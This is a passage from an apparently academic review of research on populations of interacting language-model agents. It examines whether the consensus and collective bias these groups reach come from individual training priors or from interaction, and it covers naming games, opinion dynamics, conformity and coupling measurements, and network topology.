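
Large populations raise a difficulty for any claim that agents were neutral at the start. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* models agents that have a slight, constant lean *h* towards one of two words, and estimates the probability that this word wins as

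$$P \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-mNh/\alpha}}$$

where *N* is the number of agents, *m* the number of words in each message and *α* how far a listener moves towards what it hears. Take one word per message, *α* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.02, which corresponds to choosing the word 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. The favoured word wins about 58% of the time among 8 agents and practically always among 800. In the paper's own experiments, groups of 8 GPT-4o agents varied in whether they chose "Dog" or "Cat", and groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

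A preference of half a point would count as neutral in both solo tests described above. Some apparent cases of induction in large populations could therefore be amplification of a preference too small for the baseline to detect. Reversals are better evidence of an effect other than amplification, since amplifying a small preference for one word cannot make the other word win.

### The same agents under different rules

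Even with a complete table of responses, the outcome can depend on which agents meet. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* reused the stored tables and changed only which agents could meet. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won under every arrangement. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Among 10,000 agents that could all meet each other, "she" beat "he" in every run, but when each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 95% of runs.

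With fixed neighbours, Llama populations could also agree on "old" or "young". Populations of 1,000 or more had never done so when any agent could meet any other. Agreement disappeared again when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, so the agents needed to meet the same partners repeatedly. A test of one agent could not have shown this without a model of who meets whom.

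The effect of group size also depends on what each agent sees. In the naming game, an agent learns only what its current partner chose, and larger populations have more predictable winners. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents that see the whole group. These agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as the group grew, until coordination became practically impossible. The finding that larger groups are more predictable therefore applies to one kind of game, not to language models in general.

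*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tests how much of an agent's situation has to be included when measuring the agent alone. The agents, copies of the small model Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. The researchers presented the model with each possible situation 200 times. An agent shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when the same fraction, 20 of 100, had done so.

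Predictions that used both numbers closely matched simulations of 1,000 agents, although two posts spread slightly earlier than expected. Predictions that used only the fraction often failed. They missed a cascade that reached about 73% of the population when a post supporting gun ownership spread on a network where most agents followed few accounts. Baumann and Starnini note that the success of the predictions using both numbers is expected, because their agents have no memory and respond only to what the prompt shows. A solo test can predict a group's behavior if it covers the situations the agent will meet there. The failures are more instructive, because they show that a solo test can badly mislead if it leaves out something the agent responds to.

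The number of queries needed to cover those situations grows quickly. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million for each post. In the naming game, extending the memory from five rounds to ten would raise the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. Keeping five rounds but offering ten words, as in the original experiment, would raise it to about 10 billion. When agents converse freely, listing every possible memory is impractical, so for most deployed systems researchers would have to sample histories or find a simpler way to describe them.

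### Learned, emergent or both

In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, the stored table holds everything that training contributed. The other factors are the number of agents, how they meet, the memory rule and chance. The researchers can use the table and these factors to compute which word a large population will choose, without using the model again. They could not predict this by testing an agent only with an empty memory, because that test covers just one of the table's 1,365 entries.

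One could argue that the bias was learned and that the solo test missed it because it included no mismatch. The invented agents do prefer A before they meet, but this preference, the 0.6, shows only after a mismatch. On this view, interaction reveals a bias that each agent already had.

That is true of the 0.6 but not of the outcome, because the chance of settling on A is 59.6% for two agents and 100% for a very large population of the same agents. With GPT-4o's "she" and "he", changing who meets whom reversed the winner. The collective bias is learned in the sense that every response behind it comes from training. It is also emergent in the looser sense introduced earlier, because it forms through local exchanges and no agent contains it. A researcher who reserves the word for patterns with no source in human text would not call it emergent.

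Flint and colleagues take a similar position. They suspect that pretraining, post-training and the prompt all contribute to individual bias, but they write that collective bias "cannot be reduced to a simple reflection of individual-level tendencies". They attribute it to how each model's policy, the statistics of its training data and the memories that agents accumulate interact.

Their statement holds if "individual-level tendencies" means an agent's preferences when its memory is empty. If it means the agent's whole policy, their own simulations count against it, because they reproduce the collective bias from individual policies and the rules of the game. They also cite the large differences between models as evidence that collective bias emerges from this interplay. Those differences are at least as strong evidence for the role of training, because every model played the same game.

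The table cannot show where its entries came from, because recall and habit could produce the same ones. A probability of 0.6 after a mismatch could likewise come from either pretraining or post-training.

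## Changing the agents' starting preferences

A full table of an agent's responses can predict what a population will do, but it does not show which responses the result depends on. Experimenters can find out by changing the agents' starting preference and running the group again. If the outcome changes to match the new preference, the preference drives it. Interaction drives the outcome when groups with identical starting preferences reach different outcomes, each the one favored by that group's early exchanges.

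Agents with no preference can still agree by chance. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, 24 GPT-4o agents chose among three labels, and each label won some of the trials. The paper attributes this to agents exchanging single words instead of probabilities. In its model, a perfectly balanced group would stay balanced forever if agents shared their full probabilities, but a single word is a random draw that can give one label a lead. Removing every preference would therefore not prevent consensus, but chance would determine which label won.

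### Relabelling the options

The mildest intervention changes the names of the options without changing the model. Suppose a model chooses between A and B, and picks A too often. It may favour the letter A or whichever option comes first, and as long as A comes first, both explanations predict the same choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reversed the order in a set of repeated games and found that A still received the extra probability, which means the preference was for the letter rather than the position.

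Without this check, a model's preference for a letter can be mistaken for a social disposition. In the main experiment of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the options are always A and B, in that order, and A is the cooperative choice in all four games, so a model that merely favoured the letter A would look cooperative. The paper lists this as an unresolved question.

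Some experimenters randomise the labels instead. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) draws one of six pairs of letters for each trial and shuffles the order of the two options in every round. A preference for one letter then sometimes favours cooperation and sometimes defection. It cancels out in the average, though it may still decide any single choice.

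This remedy is harder to apply in the naming game, because the label is the outcome being measured. Shuffling the word list removes the effect of position but leaves any preference for M over Q. Flint Ashery and colleagues note in their reply that their precautions concerned individual bias, not the collective bias that appears later. A stricter design would give agents private names for the options, so that half of them see the first option as M and the other half see it as Q, with a program translating between them. Any preference for a letter, including one that appears only after a mismatch, would then lead the two halves to favor different options. If the group still agreed, the reason could be a shared habit of copying but not a shared preference for a letter.

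Experimenters can also relabel the agents. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied groups that mixed several model families. Agents from the same family might side with each other because they were trained similarly, or because they can see that they belong to the same family. Without labels, no factions formed. When the experimenters gave agents false family labels, the factions followed those labels and matched the true families only very weakly. Arbitrary colour names also produced factions. Similar training therefore does little to explain who sided with whom, although the habit of siding with agents that share one's label is itself learned.

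### Assigning opinions in the prompt

An experimenter can also assign each agent a starting opinion. This changes the agent's first stated opinion but not the preference in its weights, so the results have to be interpreted differently. If the group's final opinion follows the assigned ones, the built-in preference had little effect. That preference probably outweighed the assigned opinions if groups reach the same final opinion wherever they started.

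In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents personas with opinions spread evenly from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and reported its own view, which a separate model converted into a score. The researchers phrased each of 15 topics with known answers once as a true claim and once as a false one. The groups' average opinion started at 0 and moved to −1.33 on the false claims and +0.52 on the true ones.

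Assuming that the effects add, the two shifts correspond to a pull of about 0.9 towards the truth and another of about 0.4 towards disagreeing with whatever the claim was. If the agents had only moved towards the truth, the shifts would be about the same size. The results for global warming fit this. Ten agents who all began by strongly agreeing that it is a hoax ended at −1.3, rejecting the claim. Ten who began with the same belief, worded as strongly denying that global warming is real, moved only from −2 to −1.2, so they still denied it.

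Chuang and colleagues also ran agents that never interacted and gave their opinion ten times. These agents also tended to drift towards the truth, which suggests that much of the drift did not require interaction.

### Comparing final and initial opinions

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, turns this idea into a test. Groups start from different average opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, and Yang fits a line relating the final average to the initial one. The predicted relation is:

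$$\text{final mean} = (1-k) \times \text{initial mean} + k \times \text{prior}$$

The prior is the answer the model gives when asked alone, and *k* is the weight of the prior in the result. The slope of the line is 1 − *k*. For a question to which the model's own answer is 71, the formula gives:

| *k* | Final mean from a start of 15 | Final mean from a start of 90 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 90 | 1 |
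| 0.5 | 43 | 80.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 71 | 71 | 0 |

The formula comes from treating an agent's opinion in each round as a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions (weight *c*, which Yang calls the coupling gain and measures separately), the prior (weight *q*) and its own assigned opinion (the remaining weight). If all agents have equal influence, the group settles where *k* = *q*/(1 − *c*). So *k* depends on how much agents listen to each other as well as on the prior's weight. With *q* = 0.2, *k* is 0.22 when *c* is 0.1, and 0.5 when *c* is 0.6. Agents that listen more to each other give less weight to their assigned opinions, so the prior they all share has more influence on where the group settles.

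Yang first tested four models on six claims. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, the average shift from the starting opinion never exceeded 1.5 points. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 groups shifted down by 46 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro groups by 18, and Gemini 3.5 Flash groups hardly at all. On the claim that vaccines are harmful, the shifts were 28 points for Claude, 27 for GPT-5.5, 6.5 for DeepSeek and 0.4 for Gemini.

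The prior for these last two claims is at the bottom of the scale, which could distort the slope because answers cannot go any lower. Yang therefore added three numerical facts whose answers are away from the ends of the scale. The table gives the slopes, each averaged over three repetitions.

| Model | Earth, water (71%) | Human body, water (60%) | Air, oxygen (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
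| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups reached the model's own answer whether they started above or below it, so a limit at the end of the scale cannot explain the result. Gemini groups mostly stayed near the opinions in their prompts, and DeepSeek groups did the same on two of the three facts.

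Yang treats a slope near 1 as the mark of averaging between agents. But the slope would also be 1 if the agents ignored each other and kept their assigned opinions, because the group's average would never change. The slope alone therefore can't show that the agents interacted, and one also has to check whether their opinions moved closer together. They did in another of Yang's experiments, where DeepSeek agents that could all see each other ended with a spread of only 3.6 points.

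Yang also uses the test to reinterpret Chuang and colleagues' finding that agents converge on the truth. Yang argues that the finding depends on the model, and that it mixes genuine averaging on debatable claims with the model's prior on settled facts. The dependence on the model is well supported. The claim about mixing is less fair, because Chuang and colleagues chose only topics with known answers and named the lack of debatable ones as a limitation. Yang's results narrow the scope of their finding more than they overturn it. Yang also tested different models, released years after GPT-3.5.

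### When the prior wins

Yang labels a group that returns to the prior an "artifact". The label suits a researcher simulating people who believe the Earth is flat, but the prior may simply be knowledge. Geographers told to start from the view that water covers 15% of the Earth would soon end up near 71%, and nobody would call their agreement an artifact. Yet the Qwen groups that corrected a false starting figure fail Yang's test, while the Gemini groups that kept it pass. Whether resisting a group's false view is a defect depends on what the agents are for.

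An agent's first answer may not reveal all of its prior. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from symptoms and revise their answers over five rounds. The probability they gave the correct disease repeatedly rose above the highest value any agent had given at the start. Averaging cannot produce this, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. Pokharel and Dantu attribute the rise to a hidden belief that keeps influencing each agent's answers. Including that belief improved predictions of held-out runs for Llama-3.1-70B groups but worsened them for gpt-oss-20b groups. The agents may instead have reasoned better when asked again. Under either explanation, a prior measured from one solo answer could be wrong.

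Models' priors can also outweigh their assigned starting positions on debatable subjects. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) assigned 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash positions for, against or neutral on topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work, and let them exchange messages for 80 rounds. The agents usually reached a consensus. A classical model, in which agents repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions, correctly predicted the category of that consensus in only 32% of cases, no better than guessing among the three categories. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to become more favourable.

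The same classical theory did predict how quickly the agents' disagreement shrank, based on who could see whom and how much weight the prompts gave each agent's own view. The pattern of exchanges thus determined how fast the agents agreed but was little help in predicting what they would agree on.

This seems to conflict with Yang's finding that groups average their opinions on debatable claims. The models and message formats differed, and Yang's runs were also shorter, at only a few rounds. In Yang's experiment, the agents that moved were anchored more to their latest opinion than to the assigned one, so a weak pull towards the prior builds up over the rounds. If each round moves the average 5% of the way towards the prior, the starting opinion keeps 81% of its weight after four rounds but less than 2% after 80. A short experiment would find a slope near 1, and a long one with the same agents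 would find a slope near 0.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar drift with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They prompted each agent to start at one of five positions, from complete disagreement to complete agreement, but opinions still moved towards a point that depended on the model and the topic. Allowing for this drift reduced their prediction error by up to 88%. Copies of one model still share a prior when they are assigned different opinions, so they are not independent of one another.

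### Adding to an option's score

An experimenter can change the preference itself by adjusting the model's scores for the options before the program picks one. Some model providers let users add a fixed amount to the score of a chosen word. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used this to give agents a preference of known size. The agents did two tasks, neither of which had a correct answer. In one, they chose between the symbols O and I. In the other, they decided whether Jane or John should do a job, such as arranging food or coordinating security. Agents answered alone in the first round, then saw the others' answers and updated their own.

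Okawa describes the groups with an equation from the physics of magnets. For two options it can be written as:

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{\lambda z\, m_t + h}{T}\right) + \text{noise}$$

Here *m* is the share of agents choosing one option minus the share choosing the other, *λ* is an agent's conformity, *z* is the number of other agents it sees, and *T* is the temperature. The lean *h* combines the model's own preference with the effect of the added score. Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1 and leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged, so each round multiplies a small lead by about *λz*/*T*. The lead fades if this factor is below 1 and grows until the group is nearly unanimous if it is above 1, so conformity has a critical level relative to noise.

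Take a slight lean, *h*/*T* = 0.05, and a large group that starts evenly divided. The equation gives:

| *λz*/*T* | Final value of *m* | Agents choosing the favoured option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 98% |

Chance makes the threshold less sharp in small groups, so Okawa expected a gradual change with the 11 agents in the main experiments. Sweeps of the added score and the temperature confirmed this for GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. A large added score led to agreement on the favoured option. At low temperatures, even a small added score could produce near-unanimity, while higher temperatures weakened the effect.

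However, a low temperature also strengthens an agent's preference when there is no interaction. With a lean of 0.1 and no influence from other agents, the equation gives *m* = 0.10 at a temperature of 1 and 0.76 at a temperature of 0.1. Strong agreement at low temperatures therefore does not by itself show that interaction amplified the preference. Growth in agreement after the independent first round is better evidence. In the Jane and John task, Llama 405B groups with a moderate lean became almost unanimous within a few rounds.

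Okawa then fitted the equation to the debates of 11 models to estimate each model's own lean and conformity. A strong lean with weak conformity can end in the same consensus as a weak lean with strong conformity, so a single setting isn't enough to tell them apart. Varying an added score of known size allows separate estimates.

In the Jane and John task, the Llama models and one version of Qwen leaned towards almost neither name but clearly conformed. DeepSeek conformed most strongly and also leaned towards Jane. The GPT models varied in their leans, and their estimated conformity was negative. Estimates of conformity were similar in the O and I task, where the leans were smaller.

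Okawa interprets the negative values as weak conformity, but in the equation they mean that agents move away from the majority, which would dampen a group's lean. This is hard to reconcile with the amplification that Okawa reports in GPT groups. The conflict may arise because a nearly unanimous group changes too little for a fit to determine how its agents respond to each other.

In a more convincing test with groups of three, Okawa estimated the parameters of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek only from groups of identical agents, then used them to predict how mixed groups would behave. The predictions were close. As the added score varied, *m* ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones, where the models' different responses partly averaged out.

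The curve also shows why fitting a straight line from initial to final opinion can mislead. When conformity is above the critical level and the lean is small, agreement on either option is stable, and the group's starting opinions can decide which one it reaches. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* fits the same kind of curve to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the region where agreement on either opinion can last. The pair "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" fell outside it, and groups moved to renewable energy from every start. In the earlier example of gender self-identification, a researcher who tested only starts from an even split upwards would find a slope of zero and wrongly conclude that the prior always determines the outcome.

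A fixed addition to the score also leaves preferences that depend on an agent's history uncorrected. Take the invented agents from the previous section that choose A with probability 0.45 in the first round and 0.6 after a mismatch. Pairs of them settle on A 54.5% of the time. An experimenter could add just enough to A's score to make the first choice even. But the same addition also applies after a mismatch, where it raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.647:

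$$P(\text{settle on A}) = 0.25 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.647^2}{0.647^2 + 0.353^2} \approx 0.635$$

The agents would now pass a solo test for neutrality, yet their collective bias would be larger than before.

### Fine-tuning the agents

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so the new preference can show in every context. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that used models now several generations old. The researchers staged debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration between agents with Republican and Democratic life stories. Some debates included a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", to reveal the model's own position. Throughout each debate, the agents privately rated the seriousness of the issue from 0 to 10.

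The partisan agents drifted towards the third agent's position, whether or not it took part in the debate. Even Republican agents debating other Republican agents became more moderate. In contrast, Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in which like-minded groups of people became more polarised.

To test whether the model's own position caused the drift, the researchers changed that position. They asked an agent with a partisan life story 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 examples. They then repeated the debates with the original life stories. After training on Republican answers, all the agents rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect. Since the prompts were the same, the new weights must have caused the change.

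The training also reduced the model's general ability, but that loss does not explain the shift in opinion. In the debate on racism, the heaviest version of the basic training lowered the third agent's final rating from 8.4 to 1.9 and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 59.0% to 48.6%. A different version, which also trained the model to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones, lowered the rating further, to 0.4, but the MMLU score only to 57.0%.

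But these tests did not measure how far agents give way to each other, which the training may also have changed. Learning from 2,000 firmly partisan answers might make a model more stubborn as well as more Republican. In Yang's formula, either change could produce the same result. Suppose a group starts at 60 on a scale of 100, with a prior of 20 and *k* = 0.5, and ends at 40. Fine-tuning could lower the final mean to 30 by moving the prior to 0, or by leaving the prior alone and raising *k* to 0.75. Running the fine-tuned agents from several starting opinions would help to separate the two, because the slope of the final mean against the starting mean would stay at 0.5 in the first case and fall to 0.25 in the second.

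## Changing what the agents learn about each other

Experimenters can also keep the agents' preferences fixed and change what each agent learns about the others. The weights and the rules of the task stay the same, so a reliable difference in behaviour must come from the changed information. Observation alone cannot establish that cause because a collective pattern does not reveal which rule produced it, as *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues.

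### Cutting the channel

The bluntest intervention is to remove the other agents. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) compared seven agents in a group conversation with the same agents working alone, and looked for five social traits in their messages, including leading and agreeing. At least one trait appeared in 64.3% of the group messages but only 4.2% of the messages from isolated agents. The paper presents this as confirmation that the behaviour emerged in the group. But an isolated agent has nobody to lead or agree with, so these traits would mostly disappear even if every agent had learned in training to agree with whoever speaks to it.

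Every message from another agent gives the model information about that agent. It also acts as a prompt, and may lead the model to draw on patterns it learned from human text, such as how people usually behave in meetings. Blocking the messages removes both the information and the prompt, so a behaviour that disappears may have depended on either.

A more precise control removes one feature of the message and keeps the rest. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) leaves a suggested answer in the prompt but deletes the speaker who suggested it. An agent that still moves towards the answer is responding to the claim rather than to a peer. As the title indicates, this response to the claim alone accounts for most of the conformity.

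### Asking again without a message

Language models often change their answers when asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the apparent influence between agents comes from this. Five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions independently. Where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, starting from its first answer each time. In the first condition it saw nothing from its peers, in the second it saw their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasons.

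Across 5,200 combinations of agent and question, 37% of answers changed with no peer information, 47% changed after the agent saw its peers' answers, and 51% changed when it also saw their reasons. Without the no-peer condition, an experimenter might have attributed all the changes in the other two conditions to peers.

Hao and colleagues count an agent as conforming if it kept its answer in the no-peer condition but adopted a peer's answer after seeing one. Of the agents that kept their answer in the no-peer condition, 29.3% conformed. Some of these changes may still be random. Suppose an agent changes its answer 30% of the time whatever it sees, and its new answer always happens to match a peer's. It will keep its answer in the no-peer condition 70% of the time, and in 30% of those cases it will count as conforming, although its peers had no effect.

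Real agents are not all equally changeable, so chance probably explains less than this example suggests. Of the agents that changed their answer without peers, 70% also changed it after seeing peers' answers, compared with 33% of those that kept it without peers. Running the no-peer condition twice would show how many agents that kept their answer the first time change it by chance. The rise from 37% of agents changing their answer without peers to 47% with them is safer evidence that peers mattered, but it misses cases where peers kept an agent from changing its answer or affected which new answer it chose.

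The baseline has to use the same model and wording as the experiment. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On the main set of questions, the no-peer rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. The control also affects whether discussion appears to help. Majority votes were right 77.35% of the time both after agents exchanged answers and reasons and after they reconsidered alone.

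### Replacing and replaying messages

An experimenter can also keep the conversation and replace a single message. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* does this for 38,400 decisions. Each agent keeps its instructions and the earlier conversation, but receives one of two standard messages from its partner, along with an invented record of the partner choosing A or B. Each message is paired with each record, so the experiment can measure the effect of what the partner said separately from the effect of what it supposedly did.

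Hao and colleagues used invented peer answers to vary how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agents' accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer helped little, so the agents mostly did not recognise the right answer when only one peer proposed it, and the number of peers behind an answer mattered a great deal.

Replaying part of a game shows how a changed message affects what happens next. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) starts with 30 social-deduction games, in which players try to identify who is secretly working against them. The program saves the game state at the start of each game day, then replays the day with one player's speeches rewritten in a different style. The model behind the agents can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, so the program also replays each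 day without rewriting anything. Differences count as effects of style only if they exceed those in these control replays.

A stricter design would give an agent a partner's messages recorded in another run. The messages are real, but the recorded partner cannot react, so only the live agent can be influenced. The first pair of invented agents in the section on solo testing keep their letter for good once they match. When both are live, they always end in agreement. When one plays against a recording from a different pair, the two end on the same letter only about 84% of the time, because the live agent may settle on a letter that the recorded one later abandons. Mutual adjustment accounts for the 16-point difference. But the live agent follows the same rule for responding in both cases, so the comparison cannot show where that rule came from.

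### Measuring how far one agent moves another

Yang turned message replacement into a measure of coupling. The agent's own opinion and instructions stay fixed while a neighbour's stated opinion takes different values on a scale from 0 to 100. Yang fits a line to the agent's answers, and its slope is the coupling:

$$c = \frac{\text{change in the agent's answer}}{\text{change in the neighbour's stated opinion}}$$

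An agent with a coupling of 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with a coupling of 1 follows it completely. Coupling ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so raising the neighbour's opinion by 10 points moved DeepSeek's answer by 4.3 points. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

Yang then presented the number without attributing it to anyone. DeepSeek's coupling was 0.50 when the number was unattributed and 0.47 when it came from a neighbour, and Claude's was 0.09 and 0.11. In this task, agents apparently treated a neighbour's opinion as one more piece of evidence. The coupling therefore measures sensitivity to a number in the prompt, which is necessary for social influence but not specific to it.

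Coupling also depends on how the neighbour expresses its opinion and how many neighbours there are. When one neighbour gave an argument in words instead of a number, GPT-5.5's coupling rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. With five neighbours giving numbers, Claude's coupling rose from 0.15 to 0.42. Yang therefore measured how far an agent moved towards a group of neighbours who argued in words, and compared this with what happened when six agents debated in words.

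| Model | Coupling to one neighbour's number | Movement towards a group arguing in words | Final spread of opinions among six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The two models that moved least towards a single neighbour were the only ones whose groups converged. DeepSeek agents nearly agreed when they exchanged numbers, but stayed far apart when they exchanged arguments. Across 16 models, movement towards a group correlated with the final spread at −0.70, so this movement accounts for about half the variation in spread. Mixtral-8x22B was an exception, because it moved readily towards a group in the measurement but its own groups stayed divided.

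These results show that researchers have to measure coupling under the conditions in which the agents will interact. The results do not separate the effects of interaction from those of training, because an agent's response to its peers is itself learned.

In psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, people went along with a unanimous group's wrong answer about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person dissented. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) repeated the comparison with 12 language models, each facing seven peers. Average conformity barely changed, from 13.3% without a dissenter to 14.1% with one. But conformity fell slightly in all four models with at least 27 billion parameters and rose in five of the smaller ones, by 9.6 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B. The peers gave the same kinds of answers to every model, so these differences must come from the models themselves.

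### Hiding the group and changing who sees whom

An experimenter who hides some agents from others has to decide whether to tell the agents about it. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) tests both options in a four-player game. In the first version, the prompt includes a warning that some players' messages are hidden and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" In the second, the agent simply receives fewer messages, and the prompt no longer gives the number of players. If cooperation fell only in the first version, the likely cause would be the warning, which can trigger learned caution. A fall in the second would have to come from the missing messages or the vaguer description of the group.

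*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) varied how many others each agent could observe. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B played six games for 20 rounds. Agents always received a short summary of the group's last result, and each link let one agent see another's past actions. The number of links ranged from zero to 90, which let every agent see the past actions of all the others.

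More links between agents tended to help the group, or made no clear difference, in three games where copying others generally serves the common goal, but tended to hurt it in three games where individual and group interests conflict. The split is suggestive, but Ilami and Heydari's p-value was 0.05, the smallest their test could give with three games on each side. In a public-goods game, where contributions cost the giver but benefit everyone, groups did best with no links. Ilami and Heydari note that seeing others could have spread generosity just as well, but in this population it mainly spread low contributions. Whether generosity or low contributions spread presumably depends on what the model learned, and an experiment with one model cannot show whether others would respond the same way.

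Adding links also adds text about other agents to the prompt, which might change behaviour by itself. Ilami and Heydari avoided this in a second experiment by keeping the number of links at 40 and changing only their arrangement. In the three games with conflicting interests, groups divided into two tight clusters joined by a bridge did 13% to 33% worse than groups with the best arrangement. Since the total number of observations was the same, the difference must come from who observed whom.

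*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* controls its agents even more tightly by using stored tables. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the size of the committed minority typically needed to overturn a convention differed solely because of its members' positions. It was about 3% of the population if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they occupied random positions and 35% if they occupied the least connected ones.

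### Guessing a hidden sum

Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, trying to make their guesses add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not see each other's guesses or know the group's size. If all ten follow the same search strategy, they raise or lower their guesses together and keep overshooting. To hit most targets, some agents have to guess differently from others.

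Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but none provides alone. Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the next total is too high only if their guesses differ. Knowing one guess says nothing about the next total, but knowing both determines it. One of Riedl's measures applies this idea to the whole group:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

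Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, and *X*ₖ,ₜ is how far agent *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the target. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *S* is positive when the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when each is measured separately and the amounts are added up.

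Shared feedback could produce a positive *S* even if no agent takes the others into account. When the total is too high, all the agents are told so and lower their guesses, which makes the next error predictable from the last. Riedl therefore also subtracted the guesses of simulated agents that follow a search strategy mechanically, and *S* remained positive overall. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed a 5% significance test on this measure, fewer than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling 600 groups.

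Two shuffling tests help locate the dependence. The first randomly reassigns the guesses within each round among the agents. The group's total stays the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role, so a drop in synergy shows that it mattered which agent made which guess. The second cuts the game into two-round blocks and rearranges them. This keeps each round's guesses together but breaks up the sequence, so a drop in synergy shows that the order of events mattered.

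Riedl says the second test disrupts alignment between agents while preserving each agent's own dynamics. In the detailed procedure, however, the blocks move together for all agents, which also disrupts each agent's response to its own past, so the test cannot isolate adaptation between agents. More generally, shuffling detects dependence in the record but does not show where it came from. A group whose members had learned from human text to compensate for others would pass both tests as easily as one that had worked out its roles during play.

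Riedl also varied the prompt, with 200 groups in each condition. The last column shows whether three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error better than they did in shuffled data.

| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Did trios predict the next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: the rules and advice to search by halving the range | 37% | No |
| Persona: the same, plus a character with a job and personality | 44% | No |
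| Theory of mind: a persona, plus advice to consider what others might guess and complement them | 18% | Yes |

Agents also differed from each other more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently with the theory-of-mind prompt. Riedl concludes that this prompt turned a collection of agents into an integrated group. But the groups' success rates did not differ significantly, and part of the result depends on how one divides the guesses into categories. With three categories instead of two, the theory-of-mind groups showed no pairwise synergy after Riedl removed steady trends (p = 0.99), yet they were the only groups to show it when compared with the mechanical searchers (p = 0.025).

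The feedback was the same in all three conditions, so the prompts must have changed how agents used it. The instruction to imagine the other players probably drew on abilities the model learned in training. Consistent with this, the small Llama-3.1-8B largely failed to develop such coordination, while three more capable models gave results similar to GPT-4.1's. The coordination needed both the learned ability and the shared feedback, and the experiment does not measure how much each contributed.

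### A third cause on Moltbook

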